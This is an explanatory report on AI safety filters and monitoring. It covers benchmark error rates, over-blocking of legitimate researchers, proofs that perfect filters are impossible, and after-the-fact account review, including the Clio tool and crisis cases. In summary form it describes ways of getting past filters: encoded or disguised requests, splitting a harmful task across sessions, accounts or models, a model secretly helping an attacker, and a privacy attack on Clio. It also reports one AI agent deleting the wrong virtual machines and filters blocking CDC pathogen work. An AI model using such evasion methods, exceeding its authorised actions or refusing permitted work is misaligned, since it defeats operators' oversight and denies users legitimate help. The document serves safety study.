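On a public test called XSafety, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) found that four filters flagged at least 95% of harmless items. None of the other 31 had an F1 above 67.5%, while a program that flagged every item in a half-harmful test would have an F1 of 66.7%. A filter that flags almost nothing also fails, but it has an excellent false positive rate. To avoid rewarding such filters, *BabelSafe* (2026), which compares 11 multilingual filters, highlights the best false positive rates only among those that catch at least half of the harmful items.

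The subject of a request can matter as much as its language. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested ShieldGemma-27B, an open filter from Google, on requests for misinformation in eight languages. The filter flagged none of the requests in Igbo, a language of Nigeria, but it also missed 94% of those in English, perhaps because Google had not trained it to treat misinformation as harmful.

In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test built around African languages, every family of models did best in English, where the top F1 was 98.56%. The paper calls such English results a "deceptive ceiling" because they don't carry over to languages with less training data. *CultureGuard* (2025) trained filters on 2 to 12 languages and tested them on 20, and the filters did about as well in the languages they hadn't been trained on. Most of the improvement came from going from two training languages to four. The two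 results may both be right if the 20 languages were closer to the training data than the African ones. Either way, an operator can't assume that an English score applies to users who write in Igbo.

### Harmless requests that filters block

Over-blocking means refusing or blocking requests that the policy permits, so measuring it requires a clear policy. This measurement can be hard for translation requests. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts along with ordinary tasks, such as translating or summarising them. On average, the models produced a harmful translation of 51.2% of the texts.

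Chu and colleagues count this as a failure to block, citing a professional code that requires human translators to refuse material that could harm the public. But a moderator trying to understand a threat in another language, or a historian working on propaganda, would send the same request. If the policy allows these uses, a filter that stopped every such translation would over-block. The 51.2% rate at which models carry on therefore doesn't measure how often they should have stopped.

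The study also tested filters on 94 hateful texts. When Llama Guard 3, an open filter from Meta, checked requests to GPT-5.2, no harmful translations got through if the hateful text stood alone, but 75.5% did if it was part of a longer, otherwise harmless document. Checking the document in sections of up to 300 words cut this to 3.2%. With OpenAI's Moderation API, a commercial filter, 5.3% got through when the text was in a longer document, and 1.1% when the filter checked that document in sections.

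Checking a document in sections makes a false positive more likely, because each section is another chance for the filter to make a mistake. If a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless sections and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 4.9% of harmless documents with ten sections.

Over-blocking is also common in science. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. A low average refusal rate can therefore hide a much higher rate among the people who most need answers on a restricted subject.

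In July 2026, The Next Web reported that Claude's restrictions had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. The article summarises a Wall Street Journal report and offers no source of its own for the claim. It doesn't specify what the researchers asked, how many requests failed, or whether a filter or the model's own training was responsible. If the account is right, over-blocking affected people with an urgent and legitimate need, but one incident can't show how often this happens.

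The same reporting described the opposite error. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and other chatbots gave users detailed, accurate instructions for biological weapons and poisons. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI's executives had reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often because that could block health researchers.

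### Intent and labels

Someone planning an attack could send exactly the same question as a scientist at the CDC. A filter that examines only the text must block both or neither, however well it is trained. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who send a certain question mean harm. Blocking the question is wrong 999 times in 1,000, and allowing it is wrong once, though that one mistake may be far more serious.

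The problem also affects more ordinary content. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 372 studies, distinguishes openly hateful remarks from ones that are offensive only in a particular context or towards a particular group. The second kind is harder for a filter to detect from the words alone.

Information about the user can help. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off several users whose work looked close to bioweapons research. They had got round geographic restrictions and taken steps to hide the purpose of their work. Even with these clues, Anthropic didn't know whether they were trying to develop a deadly pathogen.

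Uncertainty about what counts as harmful also affects the labels used to measure a filter. Chu and colleagues had two people label 600 model answers, and their agreement was 0.89 on Krippendorff's alpha. This measure is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If half the answers were harmful, an alpha of 0.89 would mean that the two people disagreed on about 5.5% of them. If they made mistakes independently and at the same rate, each would mislabel about 2.8% of the answers, and a perfect filter would appear only about 97% accurate when measured against one person's labels.

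The labellers agreed closely and settled their remaining differences by discussion. The best filters matched the resulting labels only about 80% of the time, so human disagreement can explain little of the filters' error. Disagreement matters more on subjects where experts often differ, as three psychiatrists did when they rated mental health replies.

Mistakes in labels can also run mostly in one direction. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) examined a widely used multilingual test and concluded that it labels too much harmless content as harmful. A filter that correctly lets such items through then appears to have missed harmful content. HaloGuard's developers have an obvious interest in this explanation, but anyone can easily check it by reading the disputed items.

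Label errors distort a filter's measured detection rate most when harm is rare. If people label a million real messages, of which 100 are harmful, and wrongly mark 0.1% of the harmless ones as harmful, they add about 1,000 false labels to the 100 correct ones. A perfect filter would flag only the 100 harmful messages, so its detection rate would appear to be 9%. Developers therefore usually measure detection on collections of known attacks and false positives on ordinary traffic, as Anthropic did. The resulting detection rate applies to the attacks in the collection, and the rate for harmful messages from real users may be higher or lower.

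## What no filter can guarantee

Better training data and larger models can lower a filter's error rates, but for some policies no amount of engineering can bring them to zero. Computer scientists have proved this under different assumptions about the model, the policy and the filter. Some of the proofs concern idealised models that no company runs, so their conclusions may not apply to deployed models.

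### Policies that an algorithm can decide

A policy is decidable if some algorithm, given any text, always finishes and correctly determines whether the text breaks the policy.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, worked out when a perfect filter can exist. They treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts, and a filter as an algorithm that reads a request and an answer, then blocks or passes the answer. A perfect filter blocks every forbidden answer and passes every permitted one. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, by blocking everything or passing everything. They assume that the language model can produce every finite text, given the right request and the right random choices. Then a perfect filter exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can correctly determine whether any given text is forbidden.

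Half of the proof is immediate. If an algorithm can decide the policy, that algorithm is itself a perfect filter. For the other half, suppose that someone has a perfect filter. They could use it to decide the policy as follows:

1. Take any text w.
2. Go through every combination of a request and a sequence of random choices, in a fixed order, until the model produces w. This search always ends, because the model can produce every text.
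3. Give the filter w together with the request that produced it.
4. If the filter blocks w, the text is forbidden. If the filter passes it, the text is permitted.

The search in step 2 is necessary because the filter also reads the request, and its verdict is guaranteed to be correct only for a request and an answer that can occur together. The procedure always finishes with the correct verdict, so the policy is decidable. An undecidable policy therefore can't have a perfect filter, whether the filter is a short program or a large language model.

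Every filter for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If it were wrong about only finitely many texts, adding a list of corrections would produce an algorithm that decides the policy, which is impossible. A filter that completely avoids one kind of mistake, either blocking permitted texts or letting forbidden ones through, must make infinitely many of the other kind. Any filter that makes random choices will still be wrong at least half the time on some text.

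### Banned phrases and running programs

A policy that forbids every text containing a phrase from a fixed list is decidable, because a simple program can read the text once and check for the phrases. A perfect filter for this policy is therefore easy to build, but the policy may not prevent much harm, since people can express the same idea in other words.

Filters can't perfectly enforce some policies about what programs do when run. Suppose an operator forbids its model to write any program that would ever delete the user's files. A perfect filter for this policy would solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this. To find out whether program A ever stops, someone could write a program B that runs A without access to any files and, if A stops, deletes the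 user's files. B deletes files exactly when A stops, so the filter's verdict on B would reveal whether A stops.

Amer and colleagues proved that any policy that judges programs only by the actions they perform is also undecidable, unless it forbids all programs or none. Their proof adapts Rice's theorem, from 1953. But a small change to a policy can make it decidable, as the table shows.

| Forbidden output | Perfect filter? | Reason |
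|---|---|---|
| A text that contains a listed phrase | Yes | A program can search for the phrases |
| A false statement about adding whole numbers | Yes | An algorithm can settle every such statement |
| A false statement about adding and multiplying whole numbers | No | Gödel's incompleteness theorem |
| A program that deletes files within its first million steps | Yes | The filter can run the program for a million steps |
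| A program that ever deletes files | No | The halting problem |

The same limit applies to training the model to be safe instead of adding a filter. If a model never writes a program that deletes files, there are also infinitely many harmless programs it cannot write.

These results rely on decades-old mathematics, and Amer and colleagues acknowledge that several are close to known theorems about computer security. Their main contribution is a single condition that separates the policies a filter can enforce perfectly from those it can't.

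### Stopping actions instead of judging text

An operator can also watch a program as it runs. Amer and colleagues define a monitor as an algorithm that checks each action a program is about to take and can stop the program before it acts. They proved that a perfect monitor exists exactly when an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions the policy forbids.

This condition is often much easier to meet. If the policy is a list of forbidden actions, such as deleting a file, the monitor only has to compare the next action with the list. Because it doesn't have to predict what the program will do, it can perfectly enforce a policy that no filter could enforce by reading the program's code.

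The approach would have suited the incident in which GPT-5.6 Sol began deleting the wrong virtual machines. A monitor that compared each deletion with the names the user had given would have stopped the first wrong deletion, even without any information about why the model had chosen that machine.

A perfect monitor of this kind must be able to observe and stop every action, and the operator must be able to list the harmful actions in advance. The monitor loses its advantage over a filter when the harm lies in the content of a message the program is about to send. It then has to classify the text, and an undecidable policy is as much of an obstacle for the monitor as for a filter. Some harmful programs perform only ordinary actions, such as writing a file, and do their damage through what they write.

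### Answers of limited length

No real chatbot can produce every finite text, because its answers have a maximum length. It can give only finitely many answers, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would be a perfect filter. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a perfect filter for any chatbot in use today.

Even with a length limit, it is very hard to see how anyone could build a perfect filter. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of exactly 1,000 tokens, so nobody could list them all. Amer and colleagues also proved that, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce the matching filter for every length limit it is given. A perfect filter for a particular limit exists mathematically, but finding it would require some other way of knowing the right verdicts.

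The theorem also doesn't measure how often mistakes happen. A filter can be wrong about infinitely many texts that almost nobody will ever see. For any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, there is a filter that lets no forbidden answer through and wrongly blocks permitted answers less often than that rate. This filter passes the permitted answers within a large but finite collection that covers nearly all use, and blocks everything else. The theorem therefore sets no minimum on a filter's average error, so an operator can't use it to excuse a high error rate.

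A related result limits how filters can be certified. If a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no algorithm can read the code of an arbitrary filter and determine whether it would ever let a forbidden text through. This is true even if the policy only bans texts that contain certain phrases. Someone can still prove that a particular filter is safe, such as one that blocks everything.

### Harm that no single answer contains

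Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to language models in *LLM Censorship* (2023). They distinguished filtering by form, which looks for particular words or patterns, from filtering by meaning, and showed that filtering by meaning can be undecidable when the text describes a program.

Because real answers have a maximum length, they added an argument that doesn't depend on unlimited text. It assumes that an answer in code is as harmful as the same answer in plain language if the recipient can decode it, and that the model can put its answers into any code the recipient asks for. Any innocent-looking answer could then be a forbidden answer in code. A filter that reads only the answer, and doesn't know which codes the recipient understands, would have to block everything or nothing.

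This is consistent with the finding that a perfect filter exists for answers of limited length. Amer and colleagues point out that their policies are fixed sets of texts, while here whether a text is harmful can depend on who reads it. Glukhov and colleagues also rely on extreme assumptions. They acknowledge that models make mistakes when following complicated instructions, and that their argument doesn't cover a filter that considers the request together with the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

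A more practical problem is that several harmless answers can add up to something harmful. Glukhov and colleagues compare this to an Isaac Asimov story in which robots that may not hurt people each perform a seemingly innocent task, and the tasks together poison someone. A filter that judges answers one at a time could be right about each of them and still fail to prevent the harm. Blocking the individual answers would also deny them to people who want them for ordinary reasons.

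Someone who combines a model's answers to produce forbidden text has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together, which limits the danger. Anyone could assemble such a text from the letters of the alphabet, but only if they already knew the text. Combined answers are therefore most dangerous when the model supplies the difficult parts and the person can manage the rest.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a way to measure this. Instead of asking whether any one answer breaks the policy, they measure how much a whole set of answers helps someone work out a forbidden fact. If the person believes the correct answer with probability p₀ before the exchange and p₁ afterwards, the leaked information is

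p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀)

With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% counts as 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but counts as only 0.02, because the person is still almost certain to be wrong.

In the experiment, two small models tried to answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry with help from a larger model behind a filter. On the biology questions, individually harmless requests leaked about twice as much information as a standard jailbreaking method, and the filter flagged them less often. The chemistry results pointed the same way, though the difference was not statistically significant for one of the small models. These results show that a system can rarely give forbidden answers and still leak a substantial amount of information. They don't measure real danger, because choosing the right option in a test is much easier than carrying out an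 attack.

Glukhov and colleagues also proved that any defence that guarantees a limit on how much harmful information leaks must make the model less useful to honest users, who often need the same facts.

The pieces of a harmful task can come from different models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) reports that two models together succeeded in 43% of attempts to produce code with security flaws, although neither exceeded 3% alone. A developer can't measure this risk by testing only its own model, and its filters can check only that model's part of the exchange.

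People can also spread their requests across sessions or accounts. *Magnet* (2026) found that detection within single sessions fails when a harmful goal extends over several, because no single session reveals the goal. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, studied harmful cybersecurity tasks divided among several accounts. A monitor that judged one conversation at a time caught these attacks about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds. Outside the laboratory, Anthropic discovered a campaign against about thirty targets by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

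The weakness comes from how little the monitor sees, so showing it more can reduce the problem. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that groups related conversations from different accounts and examines suspicious groups together. It caught the divided attacks about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. However, its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The main tests used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and a large chatbot has far more.

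### Filters that are much faster than the model

Even when a perfect filter exists, it may take too long to run. Operators want filters to be quick and cheap to run, so they usually give them much less computing power than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this difference creates weaknesses that no fast filter can remove. A revised version appeared in 2026 as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

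The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles someone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have proposed candidates, but nobody has proved any of them secure.

Under this assumption, Ball and colleagues proved that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there is a language model and a source of harmful requests that make it give harmful answers. No filter that runs significantly faster than this model can distinguish those harmful requests from the innocent ones much better than by guessing. The model also treats almost all the innocent requests exactly as an ordinary model would, so a developer who tested it on typical conversations would probably notice nothing unusual.

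The theorem covers only filters that are "significantly faster" than the model, in a precise sense. If the model's running time grows roughly in proportion to t, the filter's must grow more slowly than t^ε, for some constant ε between 0 and 1. Ball and colleagues don't give a value for ε. If it were 0.5, and we ignore constant factors, then for a model that takes a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to well under a million. A filter that always takes a tenth as long as the model is far too slow for the theorem to cover.

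The theorem supports the claim that a very large gap in computing power can make reliable filtering impossible. It doesn't establish that safety needs at least as many resources as capability, although Ball and colleagues conclude that it does. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) similarly reports that weaknesses will always exist if safety receives fewer computational resources than capability.

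Other versions of the result cover a model that cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. In that case, even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail if it still lacks the power to break the encryption. These versions need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they require a model that actively helps people get past its operator's filter.

Ball and colleagues proved that any ordinary model has a harmful counterpart that runs about as fast, and that no efficient filter on answers can tell the two models' answers apart, even if the filter has more computing power than either model. The theorem depends on a specially constructed standard of harm, which neither the model nor the filter can evaluate. Ball and colleagues suggest that harm could be similarly hard to recognise in a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of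 client.

They accept that filtering answers is easy when the harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem doesn't imply that a filter must miss a plain-English recipe for a nerve agent. If a harmful request gets past the filter on requests and the model responds with a readable recipe, a filter on answers may still catch it.

### Models built for the proof

These theorems concern models that somebody would have to build for the purpose, and Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs behave in a contrived way. They defend the theorems by arguing that an outsider who can't inspect a model must provide a filter that works for every model, and a single exception defeats any guarantee that it does. This is a good defence if the aim is a guarantee, but it gives no reason to think that a particular commercial model has the same weakness.

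They also argue that weaknesses that looked artificial have become real before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain, and people had once regarded that flaw as a theoretical curiosity. One example can't show how often this happens, since nobody counts the theoretical weaknesses that never mattered.

More direct evidence comes from experiments that Jaiden Fairoze, a researcher at Berkeley, and colleagues published in October 2025. Quanta Magazine reports that Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok answered disguised requests that their filters had failed to understand. Real products therefore have the difference in ability that the theorem depends on. But the disguises were simple, and a better filter might have recognised them. Ball and colleagues also describe the failed safeguards as part of the models themselves. If that is correct,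 the experiments provide little evidence about separate filters.

### Whether imperfect filters are worth having

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters designed without access to a model's internals, meaning its architecture and weights. Amer and colleagues conclude that a filter can be accurate enough to be useful even when a perfect one is impossible. Much of this disagreement comes from what each group expects of a filter. If safety means a guarantee against every attack on every possible model, Ball and colleagues are right. But the theorems don't show how much harm a filter would prevent on one particular model, which is what an operator needs to know when deciding whether to add one.

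Amer and colleagues offer a simple formula that helps here. Let α be the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and λ the least damage that such an answer does. The expected loss per use is then at least

α · σ · λ

Suppose one use in a million comes from an attacker, who succeeds 1% of the time and then causes at least $1 million of damage. The expected loss is at least one cent per use, or $10 million over a billion uses. A better filter that cut the attacker's success rate to 0.1% would still be imperfect, but it would reduce this minimum to $1 million and would probably be well worth its cost.

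The formula also shows why a low average error can be misleading. A filter that correctly classifies 99.99% of ordinary answers may still have a high σ, because attackers look for its mistakes. Anthropic's automated test of its filters gave strong evidence that the filters made the tested attacks harder. It couldn't show how they would do against attacks not yet invented, and a participant in the later public contest got past them with a universal jailbreak.

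Ball and colleagues reasonably recommend that auditors have access to a model's internals, but the theorems don't prove that such access would be enough. It could help with the speed problem, as linear probes do. It wouldn't make an undecidable policy decidable, because that limit applies to any algorithm that judges the model's answers, whatever information it uses.

Blocking every doubtful answer doesn't solve the problem either. Amer and colleagues argue that caution can also cause harm, because a blocked answer might have contained a warning or a remedy that somebody needed. Their theorem doesn't show that the permissible answers a filter blocks are valuable, and most may be worthless. But if the report about CDC researchers during the hantavirus outbreak is accurate, some blocked answers matter a great deal. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that operators stop promising that a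 system will never produce a given kind of harm, and instead state an acceptable error rate for a specified use and type of attacker.

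## Reviewing conversations and accounts after the answer is given

A filter has to judge a message within moments, usually with little other information. A later reviewer has more time to read the whole conversation, compare it with the user's other conversations and check whether the account has broken rules before. Review comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it can prevent further ones and sometimes get help to a person in danger.

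### From a flag to a decision

Review normally starts with an automatic flag, because nobody could read all the traffic. If there are more flags than the staff can read, the operator has to rank them. The simplest way is to put the highest filter scores first, but this ignores the account's history. Suppose one account sends a single message that scores 0.9 for self-harm, while another sends 20 messages in a week that score 0.6 each. The first account would rank higher. Yet if every score were an accurate probability and the errors were independent, the chance that all 20 messages were harmless would be 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million. In practice the errors are not independent, and a person still has to read the conversations, because a novelist writing about a suicidal character could have sent all 20 messages.

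In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described a case in which reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the company's policies and whether to tell the police. Anthropic can warn, suspend or ban users who violate its policies. OpenAI can also notify the parents of teenagers whose accounts are under parental controls, which it introduced in September 2025. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI announced a similar option for adults, who would choose a trusted contact to be notified.

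A company can respond to some conversations before a reviewer sees them. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began moving conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which the company says apply safety guidelines more consistently.

Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Banned users filed about 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or 11% of the number appealed. In the previous six months, it had reversed 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, or 3%. The rise could mean that more of the bans were mistaken or that Anthropic judged appeals more generously. Users filed only about one appeal for every 29 bans, so the number of mistaken bans may be well above 42,000. The 11.4 million bans may also include many unrelated to harmful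 answers, since Anthropic can ban people for using Claude from an unsupported country.

Reporting is simplest when a file matches the digital fingerprint of known child sexual abuse material. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such material, and 12,614 of them came from fingerprint matches. Fingerprints can't identify a user who may be suicidal or planning an attack, so reviewers rely much more on judgement in those cases.

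### How many people may be in crisis

The estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) suggest how many people a review process might have to consider. The table combines them with the 800 million weekly users that Dataconomy (2025) reported at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
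| Signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the figures don't add up to a total. They also count possible signs, not diagnoses.

OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that they could change materially. Such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the estimate. Suppose 0.05% of users showed signs of suicidal planning, and a classifier found all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else. Counting its flags would give 0.15%, three times the true share. A classifier that missed many people would make the estimate too low. OpenAI acknowledged that its method produces some false positives, but its announcement gave no margin of error.

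If reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 1.2 million people in the first row, they would need 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time staff. That estimate covers only one kind of risk at one company and doesn't include time for false alarms or for speaking to anyone. Even if the true number were a third as large, OpenAI would still have to rely mainly on the model's replies and reserve human review for a small fraction of cases.

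Human reviewers may also disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether the model's answers in such conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. Reviewers may find it even harder to decide whether a stranger is in immediate danger.

### Grouping conversations with Clio

To find patterns across large numbers of conversations, including abuse spread over many accounts, Anthropic built a tool called Clio, which doesn't show the conversations to staff. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

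1. A language model summarises some feature of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Clio then groups conversations whose numbers are similar.
3. A language model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details.
4. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description still contains private information.
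5. Analysts browse the remaining groups, from broad categories down to narrow ones.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Tamkin and colleagues checked its output for 5,000 real conversations and found no groups that revealed private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so an operator could afford to use it on large amounts of traffic.

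For safety investigations, Anthropic leaves out the protections in step 4 and lets a small number of authorised staff trace the results to individual accounts. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's policy on its own, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and banned them. Investigators also used Clio to find accounts reselling access to Claude. Anthropic doesn't use Clio's groups to ban accounts automatically, since a group can include people who have done nothing wrong.

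Anthropic also uses Clio to look for mistakes in its filters. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with how often the filters had flagged conversations in that group. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the filters had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison can reveal weaknesses nobody had thought to test for, but it would miss any mistake that Claude's ratings and the filters share.

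Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It also can't prove that a kind of misuse isn't happening.

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. In a pilot in spring 2026, the company let three outside research groups use it to study roughly 250,000 conversations each. The researchers chose the questions and saw only categories and percentages (Anthropic, 2026). A badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and such errors were hard to notice because nobody could read the conversations. If the results show violations of Anthropic's rules, its safety staff receive the aggregated data.

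Account investigations have also stopped more serious misuse. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) says it disrupted operations in seven areas between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, fraud and biological misuse. Those involved included spyware vendors and state-sponsored propagandists, according to WDBO. Anthropic also shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate, which may help stop a group that moves to another chatbot. The report can't show how many other operations went unnoticed, though.

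### Warnings without effective action

In other cases, the automated systems reportedly detected a risk but nobody acted on the warning in time. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI over his death. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm, 181 with a score above 50% and 23 above 90%. They say the flags increased from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by the month he died. They also allege that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations for signs of crisis, but that its systems never stopped any of Adam's.

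According to the complaint, the last image he uploaded showed a noose, and the moderation system gave it a self-harm score of 0%. If this is true, it shows why a user's history matters. A filter that checks each image separately can make this mistake, but a reviewer who had seen months of earlier flags would have had strong reason for alarm.

OpenAI denies responsibility for the teenager's death. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, Claims Journal (2025) reports. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says his full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Its lawyers argue that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder. In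 *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted selected parts of conversations that need more context.

Both sides' figures could be right. But if ChatGPT did direct him to help more than 100 times, it was repeatedly responding to signs of danger, which makes the lack of any further step more striking. OpenAI had few further steps available at the time. Parental notifications did not yet exist, and Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* reports that the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

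OpenAI introduced parental notifications after the lawsuit, but CCDH tested ChatGPT with simulated children in 2026 and found that parents almost never received a notification. The test doesn't show why. OpenAI's systems may have missed the danger, or the company may require stronger evidence than CCDH thought appropriate before notifying a parent.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI staff reviewed a user's ChatGPT account and banned it, but didn't contact the police. On 10 February 2026, the user, an 18-year-old in the small Canadian town, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, before taking her own life, DW reports. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her account eight months earlier. O'Leary wrote that when the company banned the account in June 2025, it found no "credible and imminent planning", its standard for a police referral.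 About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026).

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public. A ban can therefore make a dangerous person harder to monitor, because the company loses track of someone it had already identified.

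OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible, so reviewers can now refer a case even if the user hasn't discussed a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult decisions. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account under the new criteria. She also wrote that the company had started working with experts on the criteria several months before her letter, which she sent 16 days after the shooting. If the new criteria were in place before the attack, reviewing old bans might have identified this account in time. O'Leary did not mention such a review.

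OpenAI's reviewers in June 2025 didn't know which of the users they banned for violent content would become violent. Reporting them all could have sent police to many people who would never have attacked anyone. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar accounts it decided not to report, so outsiders can't tell whether its old standard was unreasonable or whether this case was a rare mistake. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

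### Filters that were switched off

Later review depends on records, and Anthropic discovered in 2026 that it had not been recording flags for one large group of users. In its August 2026 Risk Report, quoted in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic reported that its biological weapons filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even its lower category of weapons threat.

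A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Reviewers therefore received no flags from this traffic, just as they would have if nothing were wrong. The filters' measured error rates were irrelevant because the messages never reached the filters. Anthropic could have noticed the fault much sooner by regularly testing every route to its models with a harmless message that should trigger the filters.

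Anthropic still had the transcripts and afterwards used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. A Benzinga article carried by Webull reports that Anthropic fixed the fault and found no evidence of misuse, but worried that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

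This is reassuring about the 133 million exchanges but not conclusive, because Claude Sonnet 5 may have missed some harmful ones. If it had found a serious case from the previous summer, the person involved would already have had the answer for months.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about illnesses, crimes and suicidal thoughts that they may not have mentioned to anyone else. If they expect a stranger to read these conversations or call the police, some will stop asking for help, including people whom a good answer might have protected. Mistaken referrals can also do harm. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, an OpenAI spokesperson said that overly broad referrals could cause distress and unintended consequences, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack*.

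Users' privacy matters, but so does the safety of people who never used the chatbot and may suffer because of what a user does. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended after his ex-girlfriend sued the company, alleging that he had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions about her. She had no control over what he typed, and according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), she said she was in immediate danger.

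The privacy objection is stronger against some steps than others. If an automatic score leads only to a more careful reply, no other person sees the conversation. Human review exposes it to an employee, and a referral exposes it to the police, who may act on it. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's staff had already reviewed the account, so the remaining privacy question was whether to pass the information to the police. Privacy is a better argument for requiring strong evidence before a referral than for not monitoring conversations at all.

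Aggregate tools such as Clio reduce the intrusion, but they can leak information too. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by adding their own conversations to those it analysed. They extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the invented patient conversations they targeted, even when they knew only the patient's age, gender and one symptom. Clio's automated privacy check missed major leaks. The attack worked on fewer conversations when Clio analysed more at once.

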